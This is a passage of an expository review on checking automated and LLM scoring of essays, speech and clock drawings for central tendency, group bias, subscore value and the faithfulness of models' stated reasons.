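| Score | Average gap when the examiner gave this score | Average gap when the machine gave this score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.80 | 0.00 |
| 2 | +0.25 | −0.04 |
| 3 | −0.25 | +0.04 |
| 4 | −0.80 | 0.00 |

The last column shows almost no central tendency, although the middle column appears to show a serious case of it. When the machine gave an answer a 3, the examiners' average was 2.96. Choosing answers by the machine's score does not favour those that examiners marked too low or too high, so the examiners' errors largely cancel out.

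A machine with a real central-tendency fault would show gaps in both columns. For example, examiners might give an average of 3.6 to answers the machine scored 3, and 1.4 to those it scored 2. Researchers can summarise this as the slope of human scores on machine scores:

slope = correlation × (SD of human scores ÷ SD of machine scores)

A slope near 1 means the machine's scores are narrowed about as much as their accuracy warrants. A slope above 1 means the scores are too bunched together, and stretching them would help. A slope below 1 means they are too spread out for how accurate they are. For the 100 answers, the slope is 0.94.

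Prompted LLMs have not been fitted to the human ratings, so there is no particular reason to expect their scores to have the same spread. The most detailed recent tests of this used essays and drawings, not speech or video.

### University essays and the slope test

The OpRaise researchers collected 761 psychology essays from 125 students at three British universities. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the essays out of 100. The researchers tried 27 prompt designs on a fifth of the essays, chose the best one for each model, and combined the three models' marks.

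| University | Essays | Same degree class as human marker | Average difference in marks | QWK | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

Accuracy on degree class ranged from 35% to 63%, which OpRaise rounds to 35–65%. Human and AI marks differed most at the ends of the scale. On average, the models marked essays several points too low when the human mark was 75 and several points too high when it was 50. The two matched on average somewhere between the upper 50s and low 60s. The pattern remained even when prompts told the models what distribution of marks to expect and warned them against bunching.

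The project's researchers consider this a serious practical problem. In the University of Cambridge's announcement of the results, co-author Alexandru Marcoci says AI is least accurate at the boundaries between a First and an Upper Second and between a pass and a fail. British universities usually set these boundaries at 70 and 40, well away from the marks where AI and humans agreed on average.

However, the project plotted the gaps against the human marks, which it treated as the "ground truth", so part of the pattern would appear with any imperfect marker. The spread of the AI marks gives a rough check. It ranged from 0.47 of the human spread for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham. If each model's correlation with human marks was close to the combined one, the slope for predicting human marks from AI marks was about 0.65 ÷ 0.47, or 1.4, for Gemini and 0.50 ÷ 0.82, or 0.6,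 for Claude. Gemini's marks at Cambridge were probably too bunched. Claude's marks at Nottingham were too spread out for their accuracy, so stretching them would have made the errors larger.

Marking the essays again would not have helped much either, because Claude and Gemini each repeated their own mark at least 98% of the time when they re-marked a sample of 100 essays. The models also agreed closely with one another (ICC = 0.91), which explains why combining their marks did not remove the pattern.

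The bioscience essays show a different problem that can look like central tendency, in which the LLM marks barely rise with the human marks. In the model that Kay and colleagues fitted, the LLM mark rose by only 0.038 points for each extra point from the human marker. An essay with a human mark of 50 would get about 66 from the LLMs, 16 points more, and one with a human mark of 80 would get about 67, 13 points less.

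Each essay had only one human marker, so human error must account for some of the small slope. Even if half of the variation in human marks were error, a perfect machine's marks would rise by 0.5 points for each human point. A slope this small suggests that the LLMs hardly distinguished better essays from weaker ones, although Kay and colleagues write that they may broadly do so. The figure pools two models, four conditions and all the criteria, so some combinations may have done better. Stretching the scores of a machine that can't tell strong work from weak only makes its errors larger.

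### Clock drawings and the ends of the scale

In the clock-drawing test, a screening test for cognitive impairment, people draw a clock showing ten past eleven, and clinicians score it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had several LLMs score 597 drawings, with about 100 at each score level. GPT-5 did best, with 92% of its scores within one point of the human score. Yet of the 97 drawings that human raters scored 0, it scored 57 as 1, and of the 100 they scored 5, it scored 60 as 4.

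Errors at the ends of a scale can only go towards the middle, so any imperfect rater would show some pull in that direction. Comparing GPT-5 with a vision model trained on human scores helps to separate this effect from a real fault. The trained model was within one point just as often as GPT-5 (91%), but 25.6% of its scores erred towards the middle, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. This suggests that GPT-5 has a real but moderate central-tendency fault.

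The counts also suggest that GPT-5 had different problems at the two ends of the scale. It gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved a 0 and to only two of those that deserved a 1, so it could tell the two groups apart but gave 0s too rarely. It gave a 5 to 22 drawings that deserved a 5 and to 26 that deserved a 4. Giving more 5s would not have been enough, because GPT-5 wasn't separating the 5s from the 4s.

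When GPT-5 was given thirty scored examples, five for each score, the share of 5s it scored correctly rose from 22% to 52%, and the share of 0s rose from 35% to 41%. The researchers also tested whether medical language in the prompt was making the model cautious. When they removed it, accuracy on the 5s fell to 5%, so the medical language had probably been helping.

Whether such errors matter depends on where the pass mark is. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues warn about missed cases and false alarms, but they count any score of 3 or below as impaired, so scoring a 0 as a 1 or a 5 as a 4 does not change anyone's screening result. If a speaking test used the same scale and required a 5 to pass, the same errors would fail 78 of every 100 candidates who deserved to pass.

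The checks used in these studies can be applied directly to speech and video, but the error sizes can't be assumed to be the same. Prompted models have bunched their scores in speech too, as Qwen2-Audio did between 7 and 9 on sentences read aloud. At Peking Union, however, the LLM's scores for medical interviews were more spread out than the faculty's. Speech also introduces recognition errors, which can hide bunching or be mistaken for it. If a recogniser corrects weak speakers' grammar, their grammar scores move towards the middle even when the grader has no central tendency. It is therefore worth repeating the slope test with human transcripts before stretching any scores.

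## Checking for unfair differences between groups of speakers

A machine can agree closely with examiners overall and still score one group of speakers too low. Suppose 1,000 candidates take a test, the human and machine scores both have a standard deviation of 0.8, and the average squared difference between them is 0.20. QWK is then 0.84. A software update then lowers the machine scores of the 50 candidates who share a certain first language by 0.3 points each. The average squared difference rises to about 0.205 and QWK stays at 0.84, so anyone checking only these overall figures would miss a penalty that could put many of the 50 below an entry requirement.

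### Three checks and what they miss

The simplest check compares the average machine and human scores within each group. If speakers of one first language average 3.10 from the machine and 3.25 from human raters, and the standard deviation is 0.8, the group's standardized mean difference (SMD) is (3.10 − 3.25) ÷ 0.8, or −0.19. The usual limit for a group is 0.10 in either direction, stricter than the 0.15 for all candidates together. Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, trace the 0.10 limit to the 2012 framework by Williamson and colleagues. They treat a difference beyond this limit as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness.

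The choice of formula affects which groups are flagged. Loukina and colleagues standardise the machine and human scores separately before comparing them, which removes any overall difference in severity. If the machine scored everyone 0.15 points lower than the raters did, the calculation above would flag every group with that standard deviation, while their formula would flag none.

Another check compares speakers of equal ability, usually with a regression that predicts the gap between machine and human scores from the speaker's group and the human score. Researchers can also compare prediction error, the average squared gap in each group, to see whether the machine is less accurate for some groups than for others.

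Loukina and colleagues applied all three checks to a large test of spoken English with six open questions, scored from 1 to 4. They sampled 742 native speakers of each of six languages, trained scoring models on three-quarters of them and tested the models on the rest. They also built artificial scorers with known faults. The table shows how much of the variation in each scorer's errors was explained by the speakers' first language.

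| Scorer | Correlation with human scores | Mean gap | Gap at equal human scores | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score plus random noise | 0.83 | 5.8% | Not significant | 0.3% |
| Home country and test country only | 0.44 | 0.2% | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Speech engine, 77 features | 0.71 | 1.7% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| Speech engine, separate model for each language | 0.72 | Not significant | 13.5% | 0.3% |
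| Speech engine, 34 features | 0.67 | 4.5% | 3.0% | 0.4% |

The noisy scorer did not use first language, yet its SMDs exceeded the 0.10 limit for German speakers (−0.13) and Japanese speakers (+0.11). Its errors pulled high scores down and low scores up, and the German speakers averaged 3.35 while the Japanese speakers averaged 2.29. When the researchers compared groups with identical distributions of human scores, the SMDs fell below 0.02. The remedy is better accuracy at the ends of the scale, so a developer who looked for a problem with German accents would be wasting time.

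The scorer that used only countries had the opposite result. It gave people roughly the average score for their group, so the mean gaps nearly disappeared even though it used no speech. The problem showed clearly in the equal-ability check and in the SMDs, which ranged from −0.70 to 0.93 because standardising the two sets of scores separately stretched the machine's narrow range. Prediction error hardly differed between the ordinary engine and the version with a different model for each language. Because it squares the gaps, it also can't show whether a group's scores are too high or too low.

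The equal-ability check has a weakness too, because it takes the human score as the measure of ability. Suppose a German speaker and a Spanish speaker each get a 3 from one rater. The German speakers in this test had the higher average (3.35 against 2.92), so the German speaker's 3 is more likely to be an underestimate, and an accurate machine would on average give that speaker more. The difference to expect from rater error alone is roughly:

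expected gap = (1 − reliability) × (difference between the groups' average human scores)

Two raters' scores correlated at 0.66 in this test. Even a machine that gave perfect true scores would therefore score German speakers about 0.15 points ((1 − 0.66) × 0.43) above Spanish speakers with the same human score. The next table compares such estimates with the gaps Loukina and colleagues found for the 77-feature engine.

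| First language | Expected from rater error | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| German | +0.15 | +0.16 |
| Arabic | −0.06 | Not significant |
| Korean | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| Chinese | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Japanese | −0.21 | −0.33 |

For simplicity, Loukina and colleagues treated the human scores as correct, and they interpreted these gaps as a small but significant bias. By this rough estimate, only the gap for Japanese speakers is clearly larger than rater error would produce. Japanese speakers were also the only group whose SMD was outside the limit, at −0.26.

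One possible cause is that the raters scored content, which the engine did not measure. Madnani, Loukina and colleagues (2017), in *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring*, point out that a group can lose marks because of something missing from the model. If Japanese speakers' content was better than their delivery, the engine would underrate them even if it did not penalise their accent.

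Changing a scorer to do better on one check can make it do worse on another. Loukina and colleagues removed every feature that differed too much between language groups at equal human scores, leaving 34 of 77. This halved the figure for differences at equal ability but more than doubled the figure for mean gaps. They don't rank the checks in general, but they would not accept a scorer for a high-stakes international test if it gave different scores to equally able speakers from different groups.

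Scores can also differ unfairly by the equipment speakers use. In *Developing an Automatic Pronunciation Scorer*, Cai, Naismith and colleagues (2025) ran an equal-ability check on an experimental scorer for the Duolingo English Test. Its scores correlated at 0.82 with expert ratings, close to the 0.86 between raters. However, it gave lower scores to Windows users and to speakers from two language families than to other speakers with the same human ratings. Windows recordings were slightly noisier than Mac recordings, and Windows users in the training data had lower average ratings, so the model may have learned to treat poor sound as poor pronunciation. Every other scorer the researchers tested also gave Windows users lower scores.

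Cai and colleagues tested 16 groups and flagged any result with a p-value below 0.05. With that many independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 56%, so a single flagged group needs checking on new data.

### How many speakers each check needs

In Uehara's study of the ICNALE archive, the correlation between the automated fluency measure and the raters' average ranged from 0.40 for the 20 speakers from Taiwan to 0.94 for the 19 speakers from Thailand. Both groups are small, and the 95% confidence interval for Taiwan, −0.16 to 0.85, overlaps those of all the other groups with an estimate. Four more groups had only four speakers each, too few for a stable estimate. Uehara rightly draws no conclusion about fairness from these figures. Even with thousands of speakers, a correlation within a group could not reveal a uniform penalty, because taking half a point off everyone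 in the group leaves the correlation unchanged.

Small groups weaken the other checks just as much. Suppose that, in the example with an SMD of −0.19, the gaps between machine and human scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 20 speakers, the 95% interval for the SMD runs from about −0.46 to 0.09, which is compatible with a severe penalty or with none. The group would need about 200 speakers for the whole interval around −0.19 to fall below the limit of −0.10.

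Comparing speakers of equal ability divides each group across several score levels, leaving fewer speakers at each level. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) criticises an earlier study of essays in which some combinations of first language and proficiency level contained only four essays. In small groups, one large error can change the prediction error substantially, because this measure squares the gap between machine and human scores. In a group of 20, one answer that the machine misses by two points adds 0.20 to the average squared error.

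Separate checks on accent and gender can also miss a problem that affects only, say, women with a certain accent. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) studied how helpfully speech LLMs reply to different speakers, which is a different task from scoring. The gap in helpfulness between replies to men and women was more than twice as large for Eastern European accents as for any other accent. Checking combinations of accent and gender makes the groups even smaller.

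The direct remedy is to collect a larger share of recordings from small groups than their share of candidates, as WestEd's *Machines imitating humans scoring systems and the risk of bias* recommends. When that is impossible, statistical methods can help. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) proposes a test designed for small samples, although no method can recover much information from four speakers.

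### When the raters have the same bias

All these checks compare the machine with human raters, so if the raters penalise an accent, a machine that learns to do the same will pass. In the earlier example, every examiner took half a point off for a certain accent. The machine that copied them would show no mean gap for those speakers, no extra gap at equal ability and no extra prediction error. The machine that followed the rubric would have an SMD of about 0.62 for the same group and appear to favour it.

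Cai and colleagues, citing Carey and colleagues (2011) and Winke and colleagues (2013), write that experience with an accent and beliefs about who is speaking affect how people rate pronunciation. Two raters with the same background may therefore agree closely because they share a preference. Using raters with different backgrounds helps to reveal this, because researchers can compare their average scores for each group of speakers, but it does not reveal a bias that all the raters share.

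An LLM is not a safe substitute for human raters in auditing the scores. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, an LLM judge and human judges broadly agreed on which accents received the worst replies, but the LLM underestimated the size of the differences.

Detecting bias that examiners and the machine share requires evidence other than the rubric scores. For example, researchers could measure how much listeners understand by playing recordings to people who have no scoring role and asking them to write down the words or answer questions about what the speaker meant. Suppose listeners understand 90% of the words from each of two accent groups, but examiners give the groups average pronunciation scores of 3.4 and 3.0, and the machine gives the same averages. The SMD between machine and examiner scores is 0 for both groups, but intelligibility does not explain the 0.4-point difference between the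 groups. Researchers can then ask whether anything else in the rubric justifies it.

The choice of listeners affects the result, because people who know an accent well may understand more of it. For a university admissions test, suitable listeners would be the kinds of students and lecturers the candidates will meet. Word-by-word comprehension is too narrow a criterion for an overall speaking score, which also covers grammar and content. It works best for pronunciation, where researchers already have evidence of which errors matter. Cai and colleagues describe a study by Munro and Derwing (2006) in which listeners found speakers harder to understand when the speakers confused consonants that distinguish many English words than when they confused consonants that distinguish few.

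### Separating what a grader encodes from what moves its score

Researchers can also examine the grader itself. Madnani and colleagues describe trying to predict a speaker's group from the features the grader uses. If this works, the grader might be using group membership to score. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) adds a test of whether information about the speaker's group affects the score.

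The Cambridge researchers studied two graders on short answers to personal questions from BULATS, a business English test scored from 0 to 6. One uses BERT, a language model that receives only a transcript. The other uses Whisper and receives the sound as well. The method has four steps:

1. Run each speaker's answers through the grader and record its activations, the numbers it computes at a chosen layer on the way to a score.
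2. Label the speakers by a concept, such as "first language is Dutch", and train a simple classifier to separate the two groups using those numbers. The direction that best separates them is the concept activation vector.
3. For each speaker, calculate the direction in which a small change to the activations would raise the score fastest.
4. Measure the angle between the two directions and average the results over all speakers.

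Suppose a layer has only two numbers and Dutch speakers differ from others only in the first, so the concept direction is (1, 0). If only the second number raises the score, the score direction is (0, 1). The two directions are at right angles, so the measure, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, is 1, and the grader encodes first language but does not use it. If the score direction is instead (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6 and the measure is 0.4, so moving a speaker's activations in the "Dutch" direction raises the score. A value above 1 means that the same move lowers the score.

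The table gives the classifier's accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, followed by the influence measure.

| Concept | BERT, last hidden layer | Whisper, input to scoring layers | Whisper, last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level A2 or above | 87%; 0.46 | 92%; 0.83 | 89%; 0.89 |
| Level B2 or above | 80%; 0.76 | 82%; 0.93 | 79%; 0.89 |
| Female | 52%; 1.11 | 85%; 1.02 | 62%; 1.04 |
| Aged 30 or under | 54%; 1.06 | 75%; 1.01 | 59%; 1.02 |
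| First language Dutch | 66%; 0.52 | 89%; 0.96 | 71%; 0.89 |
| First language Gujarati | 66%; 1.10 | 89%; 1.00 | 71%; 1.04 |

The Whisper grader separated speakers well by gender, age and first language at the input to its scoring layers, but these attributes had little influence on the score there. Labroo and colleagues conclude that encoding an attribute is not in itself evidence of bias. The BERT grader encoded much less about the speakers, yet the direction in its internal representation associated with Dutch as a first language strongly raised its scores.

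The paper describes the Whisper grader as staying close to 1 for every first language tested. That description is harder to accept for Dutch at the last hidden layer, where the value is 0.89, the same as for the two proficiency concepts. By this measure, the Dutch direction aligns with higher scores as closely as the directions for better English do.

Neither Dutch result proves unfairness. Human examiners gave Dutch speakers an average score of 4.46 and everyone else 3.64, so the direction that separates Dutch speakers from others probably also separates strong speakers from weak ones. Gujarati speakers scored 0.45 points below the rest, which fits the values above 1. Training the classifier on Dutch and other speakers with equal human scores would reduce this overlap, but would again rely on the examiners being fair.

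Gender is a clearer test because men and women had the same average score, 3.69. The BERT grader's value of 1.11 suggests a slight penalty for women, but the classifier was barely better than guessing, so the direction it found may have little to do with gender.

The high accuracies at the input to Whisper's scoring layers also need to be confirmed on new speakers, because they were measured on the training set. The input has 2,048 numbers per speaker, and there were at most 1,657 speakers. When there are more numbers than speakers, a classifier can often separate even randomly chosen groups. The researchers limited this problem by penalising large weights.

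Labroo and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, which re-express the activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. These made every concept easier to separate but weakened the measured influence. For Dutch at BERT's last hidden layer, the value rose from 0.52 to 0.92. The grader had not changed, so a value near 1 can reflect the tool used to inspect the grader. Testing the method on a known bias is a useful safeguard. An earlier Cambridge study, which Labroo and colleagues build on, deliberately put a first-language bias into a simpler grader and confirmed that the method could find it.

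### Speech recognition errors, children and speech disabilities

Speech recognition can put a group at a disadvantage before grading begins. Cai and colleagues attribute early automated scorers' trouble with learners to recognisers designed for native speakers. They also cite a study by Saenz and Hain (2021), in which pronunciation scorers differed in their sensitivity to first language, dialect and living in a multilingual household. Uehara warns that word timings and confidence values get worse for beginners with strong accents, which could weaken fluency scores more for some first languages than for others.

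Differences in error rates are hard to attribute to accent because accent and proficiency tend to be correlated. In the Spanish lessons described earlier, the best recogniser made almost twice as many errors with learners as with instructors, but learners also hesitate more and make more mistakes. To isolate accent, researchers should compare first-language groups at the same proficiency level, checking the recogniser's output against human transcripts. Scoring both the automatic and human transcripts then shows how many points each group loses to recognition errors.

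Children's scores need a separate check even if a vendor reports good human–machine agreement for adults. Wang and Min's meta-analysis found higher human–machine correlations for children, but those figures came from different studies, with different tests and software, so they can't show whether one engine scores a ten-year-old as fairly as an adult. Validation of a school test should also compare age groups within childhood, because a speech recogniser that works for teenagers may fail with younger pupils.

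For speakers with disabilities, it is hard to predict even whether automated scores will be too high or too low. *Use of Automated Scoring in Spoken Language Assessments for Test Takers* (Loukina and Buzick, 2017) examined TOEFL speakers with documented speech or hearing impairments, and others whose answers raters had referred to a scoring leader because of signs of a speech impairment. SpeechRater tended to score both groups higher than human raters did. In a smaller subsample, the speech recogniser also made more errors with these speakers than with a control group. SpeechRater may have missed real problems with intelligibility, or the raters may have been too harsh. The study was small and the engine is now old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

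Stammering could easily lower a score based on timing. The candidate in the first example spoke 90 words in 45 seconds and paused eight times, for nine seconds in total. Suppose she has the same command of English but also stammers, which adds eight silent blocks of one second each. If she speaks at the same speed between silences, she has time for only 70 words. Her pause ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.38, and her mean length of run falls from ten words to about four. A scorer that uses only these measurements would rate her as a much weaker speaker of English.

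Whether that is an error depends on the rubric, and the test's designers should decide this before anyone trains a model. If stammering is not supposed to affect the score, researchers can shorten the silent blocks in recordings from people who stammer and score the edited versions. Any rise estimates how much the silences lowered the original score. This method works with only a handful of speakers because it compares each speaker with themselves, but it does not cover repeated sounds or words, which need a separate test.

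## Using machine scores for feedback to learners

A total score only has to place a learner correctly on a scale. Feedback also needs an accurate score on each criterion, a correct reason for that score, and advice that helps the learner improve. Agreement between machine and human totals is weak evidence for any of these.

### Correct totals from wrong criterion scores

In this invented example, an examiner and a machine score the same answer from 1 to 5 on four criteria.

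| | Fluency | Pronunciation | Grammar | Content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Machine | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

The totals match, but the machine's scores would lead the learner to practise pronunciation, one of her strengths, and neglect her grammar.

Averaging also partly cancels out random errors. If the machine's errors on the four criteria are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.8, the error in the average score has a standard deviation of 0.4. In the speaking study described in the first section, Bannò and colleagues averaged an LLM's scores for ten aspects into one overall score. Even if that average agreed well with examiners' overall scores, the ten separate scores could still be inaccurate.

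A model's average score on a criterion can be close to the human average even when agreement on individual essays is weak. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), a model's content scores averaged 0.18 points above the human scores, but agreement measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was 0.391.

Machine scores may correlate highly with human scores on every criterion only because both reflect overall ability. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how strongly essay scores on different criteria were still correlated after a statistical model had removed overall quality, which is known as a halo effect. Twelve LLMs showed a clearly larger halo effect than one group of trained raters and about the same as another.

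### Haberman's test for reporting a criterion score

Haberman (2005), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed guidelines for when to report a separate score for part of a test. The resulting rule is to report it only if it predicts the true score on that part better than the total score does. PRMSE measures how well each score predicts, as the share of variation in true scores that it accounts for.

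In an ordinary test, the PRMSE of a part score equals its reliability. *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) applies the rule to an American test for future primary teachers, with 30 questions in each of four subjects. The mathematics score had a PRMSE of 0.85, against 0.76 for the total, so it was worth reporting. The science score's PRMSE was 0.72, against 0.79 for the total. The total predicted a candidate's true science score better than the science score did, because the total used four times as many questions and the subjects were closely related.

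For machine scores, reliability is the wrong measure, because a machine can make the same mistake every time. The test can instead use the true human score on the criterion as its target:

PRMSE of the machine's criterion score = (its correlation with human scores on the criterion)² ÷ reliability of those human scores

PRMSE of the machine's total = (its correlation with the same human scores)² ÷ the same reliability

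These formulas assume that the machine's errors are unrelated to the raters' and that a straight-line formula converts each machine score into a prediction. All the numbers in the next table are invented.

| Criterion | Reliability of human scores | Correlation with machine's criterion score | Correlation with machine's total | PRMSE of criterion score | PRMSE of total | Report separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
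| Fluency | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.61 | Yes |
| Grammar | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.58 | No |
| Content | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.48 | No |

For fluency, the two PRMSEs are 0.76² ÷ 0.80 = 0.72 and 0.70² ÷ 0.80 = 0.61. Both calculations divide by the same reliability, so comparing the two correlations is enough to show which score predicts better. The PRMSE still matters because a criterion score with a PRMSE of 0.30 would predict better than a total score with 0.25 but could still be too inaccurate to show to learners.

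Bannò, Knill and Gales provide figures for a rough version of this test in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026). For the 140 essays in the ICNALE archive, they selected 12 consistent raters, adjusted their scores for severity and combined them into reference scores. The table shows the rank correlations between these reference scores and each scorer's scores for the criterion and for the whole essay.

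| Scorer | Complexity: criterion score, overall score | Logicality: criterion score, overall score | Willingness to communicate: criterion score, overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85, 0.93 | 0.81, 0.92 | 0.34, 0.91 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.75, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.76 | 0.46, 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.81, 0.76 | 0.82, 0.77 | 0.55, 0.72 |
| One human rater | 0.74, 0.76 | 0.72, 0.76 | 0.70, 0.75 |

GPT-4.1's criterion scores fail on all three criteria. Llama's pass on complexity and logicality, but GPT-4.1's overall scores predict both better. A single human rater's criterion scores also fail. The criteria held little separate information, since the reference scores for the whole essay correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with those for each criterion.

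Sinharay and colleagues describe a survey of 25 ordinary tests, 16 of which had no part score worth reporting. In simulations, a part score needed about 20 questions to be worth reporting, and a correlation below about 0.85 with the other part scores after correction for measurement error. Most speaking tests have far fewer than 20 tasks.

Part scores based on few questions can easily mislead learners. On ten science questions from the teachers' test, 6,035 candidates scored 4 or lower, roughly the bottom quarter. On two similar sets of ten questions, 34% and 49% of these candidates scored above the bottom-quarter cut-off. If the first set had been used to assign extra science lessons, many candidates would have received them because of bad luck.

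Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, offer a shortcut for planning an ordinary test:

value = 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × (corrected correlation with the rest of the test)

A result above 1 suggests that the part score is worth reporting. In a hypothetical example with a reliability of 0.80, the result is 0.92 if the corrected correlation is 0.95 and 1.02 if it is 0.80. The shortcut depends on reliability, so it can't replace a comparison with human ratings when a machine does the scoring.

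When a criterion score fails, a programme can report only the total, merge related criteria, or combine the criterion score with the total. For example, Sinharay and colleagues describe a candidate who scored 12 out of 30 in mathematics, where the average was 19.4, but whose total was close to average. Her estimated true mathematics score is 13.1 from the mathematics score alone, 18.3 from the total alone, and 14.4 from both. A training module from NCME (2025), an American educational measurement association, shows how to run Haberman's method with the R package "subscores". *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) adds significance tests that help show whether a narrow pass could be due to chance.

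### Finding a learner's own strengths and weaknesses

Haberman's test assesses how well scores can be used to compare learners with one another, but a learner usually wants to know which of her own skills to work on. Bannò, Knill and Gales therefore put the ten criteria on a common scale and compared each writer's score on each criterion with that writer's average across all ten. They counted scores unusually far below that average as weaknesses and scores unusually far above it as strengths.

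They then used F0.5 to measure how well each scorer found these strengths and weaknesses. F0.5 gives more weight to avoiding false alarms than to finding every case. A scorer that flagged everything would get 12 out of 100.

| Scorer | Weaknesses | Strengths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34 | 32 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 28 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 | 31 | 36 |
| One human rater | 31 | 35 |

These results are better than guessing but poor for feedback. A score of 34 could mean, for example, that about a third of the weaknesses the model flagged were real and that it found about a third of the real ones. The researchers conclude that LLMs tend to beat a single rater at finding weaknesses, though on average only GPT-4.1 clearly did. Two raters together beat all three models on average.

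All of these figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers used the cut-off that gave each scorer its best result on the same essays, and the human raters' own scores helped form the reference.

### Do a model's reasons match its scores?

The explanation generated for a score can sound plausible without describing what affected the score. One way to check is to remove the evidence mentioned in the explanation and score the performance again.

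In *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026), nine LLMs scored the quality of teachers' feedback from 1 to 7 in transcripts of American primary school mathematics lessons. In a separate prompt, each LLM listed the ten most influential sentences. The researchers removed these one at a time and had the same model score the transcript again.

They also trained eight smaller language models on experts' scores. They used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each sentence contributes to a prediction, to identify influential sentences for these models.

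Removing all ten sentences lowered the score from Qwen3 235B, the largest LLM, by about 0.39 points on average. Removing random sentences of similar length raised it by about 0.04. For Mistral Small, removing the sentences it listed lowered the score by only 0.03, barely more than the 0.02 drop from removing random ones.

Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is more faithful than the LLMs' own choices. Their averages don't clearly support this for each model's own scores, because the fall per sentence was nearly the same, at 0.018 for the smaller models and 0.017 for the LLMs. The calculation also lets rises and falls cancel out, so it can miss the influence of individual sentences. SHAP and the LLMs had only one or two of their ten sentences in common, but the two sets explain different models, which may use different evidence.

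The scores themselves were also inaccurate. The best trained model had a mean absolute error of 0.96, no better than giving every lesson the same score, and the best LLM had an error of 1.02. Even a faithful explanation of such a score would not help a teacher much.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that deletion tests are unreliable for LLMs, because a model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training, or react to the unnatural text that deletion leaves. An alternative is to ask the model for a small edit that would change its decision, then test whether the edit works. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at this. When prompts guided the models with rationales, their edits looked more like human reasoning but were less faithful.

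For speech, Parikh and colleagues compared the comments in their model's justifications with the model's own scores and with human scores.

| What the comment was about | Correlation with the model's own scores | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, fluency or prosody of the whole sentence | 0.84 to 0.87 | 0.61 to 0.66 |
| A particular word | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| A particular sound | 0.20 | 0.07 |

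The figures are approximate because another LLM extracted and classified the comments. Still, a correlation of 0.07 is close to chance, so an app should not show learners this model's comments on individual sounds. The high correlations for whole sentences show only that the comments were consistent with scores the model had already given.

Researchers lack an agreed way to judge the comments that AI models give with their scores. Chen and colleagues found that Gemini's reasons for its speaking scores were generally coherent, but they had no established procedure for evaluating those reasons.

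An editor can often change the supposed cause of a speech score without making the recording unnatural. If a learner is told that long pauses lowered their fluency score, an editor can shorten the pauses and submit the recording again. If the score doesn't rise, the feedback was probably wrong about the cause.

### Is moderate agreement good enough for practice?

Developers often suggest that machine scores are suitable for independent practice even when they are not accurate enough for an examination. Al-Ghezi and colleagues, for example, write that machine scoring may help promote learners' autonomy and confidence, but their study does not test feedback.

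There is a good case for using machine scores for feedback. A teacher who spends ten minutes on each recording needs five hours to comment once on a class of 30, while a machine can respond to every attempt within seconds. Learners can try again while they still remember what they said, and one wrong score does little harm. Random errors also average out. If the machine's error has a standard deviation of 1 point, the average error over 20 attempts has a standard deviation of 0.22.

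Systematic errors do not cancel out. A machine that is always one point too harsh still lets a learner see whether she is improving, but one that gives too much credit for speed encourages her to rush, even if that makes her harder to understand. Learners do adapt to software. In Tai (2022), learners talking to a voice assistant often used simpler grammar to keep the conversation going, because speech recognition handled longer sentences poorly.

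A machine's scores might have a correlation of 0.7 with human ratings because its errors are random, or because it measures speed and faster speakers usually have better English. We can't tell from the correlation alone which explanation is right. Moderate agreement is therefore enough for a rough progress indicator only if there is also evidence that learners can't raise their scores in ways that make their speech worse.

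Specific corrections need a higher standard. Suppose a learner mispronounces 10 of 100 words, and the machine flags 8 of them but also 9 of the 90 words she said correctly. It classifies 89 of the 100 words correctly, but 9 of its 17 corrections are wrong, so if she trusts them, most of the words she tries to fix will be ones she already said correctly.

### What studies of learning have found

These studies generally report Hedges's g, the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. *The effectiveness of automatic speech recognition in ESL/EFL pronunciation* (2024), a meta-analysis of 15 studies from 2008 to 2021, found an average effect of 0.69 compared with practice without speech recognition. If scores follow a bell curve, an average learner who used speech recognition would do better than about 75% of the comparison group.

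The effect was large when the software explicitly corrected learners and medium when it gave indirect feedback, such as a transcript of what it had recognised. It was large for individual sounds but small for features such as rhythm and intonation. It was also larger for learners who practised with peers than for those who practised alone. These comparisons are between studies, which may also have differed in other ways.

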